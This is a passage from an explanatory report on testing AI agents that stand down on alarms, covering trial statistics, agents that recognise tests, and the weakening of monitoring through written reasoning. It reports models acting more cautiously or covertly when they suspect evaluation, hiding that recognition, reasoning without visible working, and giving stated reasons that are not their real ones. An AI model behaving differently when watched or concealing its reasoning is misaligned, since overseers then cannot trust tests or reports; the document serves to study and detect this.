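Xiao and colleagues wanted their method to harm no more than 2% of undisturbed runs, in which observations are correct. It harmed none of the 75 they tested, but that is too few to rule out a rate of almost 4%.

A premature-exit rate of 1% could matter a lot in practice. If 8.3% of alarms are real, as in the earlier detector example, the company with 1,000 agents and 20 alarms an hour would have one premature exit about every two and a half days.

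Only some of the runs in a test count towards each limit. If testers run 25 scenarios in each of the grid's twelve cells, the danger persists throughout in only 75 of the 300 runs. Even if the agent never exits early in those 75, its true premature-exit rate could still be as high as 3.9%.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of the same scenario usually aren't. If 300 trials consist of 12 scenarios run 25 times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the test has only 12 independent results. The upper limit is then 22%. Adding scenarios is usually more useful than adding repeats, although repeats are needed to measure how consistent the agent is.

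Running more trials doesn't cover situations that the testers didn't think of. The limits apply only to dangers like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *SayDo* (November 2026), a study of models that control robots, looked for reasoning that mentioned a possible test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the runs that mentioned one were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. In one run, however, the model wrote that the scenario was probably a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but still carried out the action.

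*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether a model's statements about being in a test affect its behaviour. In one experiment, adding or removing these statements changed how often models acted covertly. In another, it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Counting the statements also understates how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without writing so, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. At least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because of test awareness, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

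If recognising a test makes an agent more cautious, the test will show fewer premature exits and more lingering than real use would. A developer who then trains the agent to leave sooner could make it reckless in real use. Training on the test cases is also risky, because the agent may learn to recognise them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises this possibility about OpenAI's training against covert behaviour, which made models less covert but more aware of their situation.

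Developers can make tests more realistic by building cases from past alarms, with the original files and messages, and scattering them among ordinary tasks. After release, they can review a random sample of real exits and compare the error rates with those in the test. A large difference would suggest that the agent was treating the test differently from real work or that the test cases were unlike real ones, and in either case the developers would know not to rely on the test.

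Reading the agent's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to find out why it stood down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One is models' need for written reasoning to solve hard problems. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve.

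Deciding whether an alarm still applies is often easier than solving a 40-minute maths problem, so a model could probably decide without writing down its real reasons. Testers can still learn about those reasons from matched pairs like those proposed for training. If an agent writes that it resumed because the project's owner approved, but also resumes when the same message comes from a stranger, the owner's approval was not the real reason.
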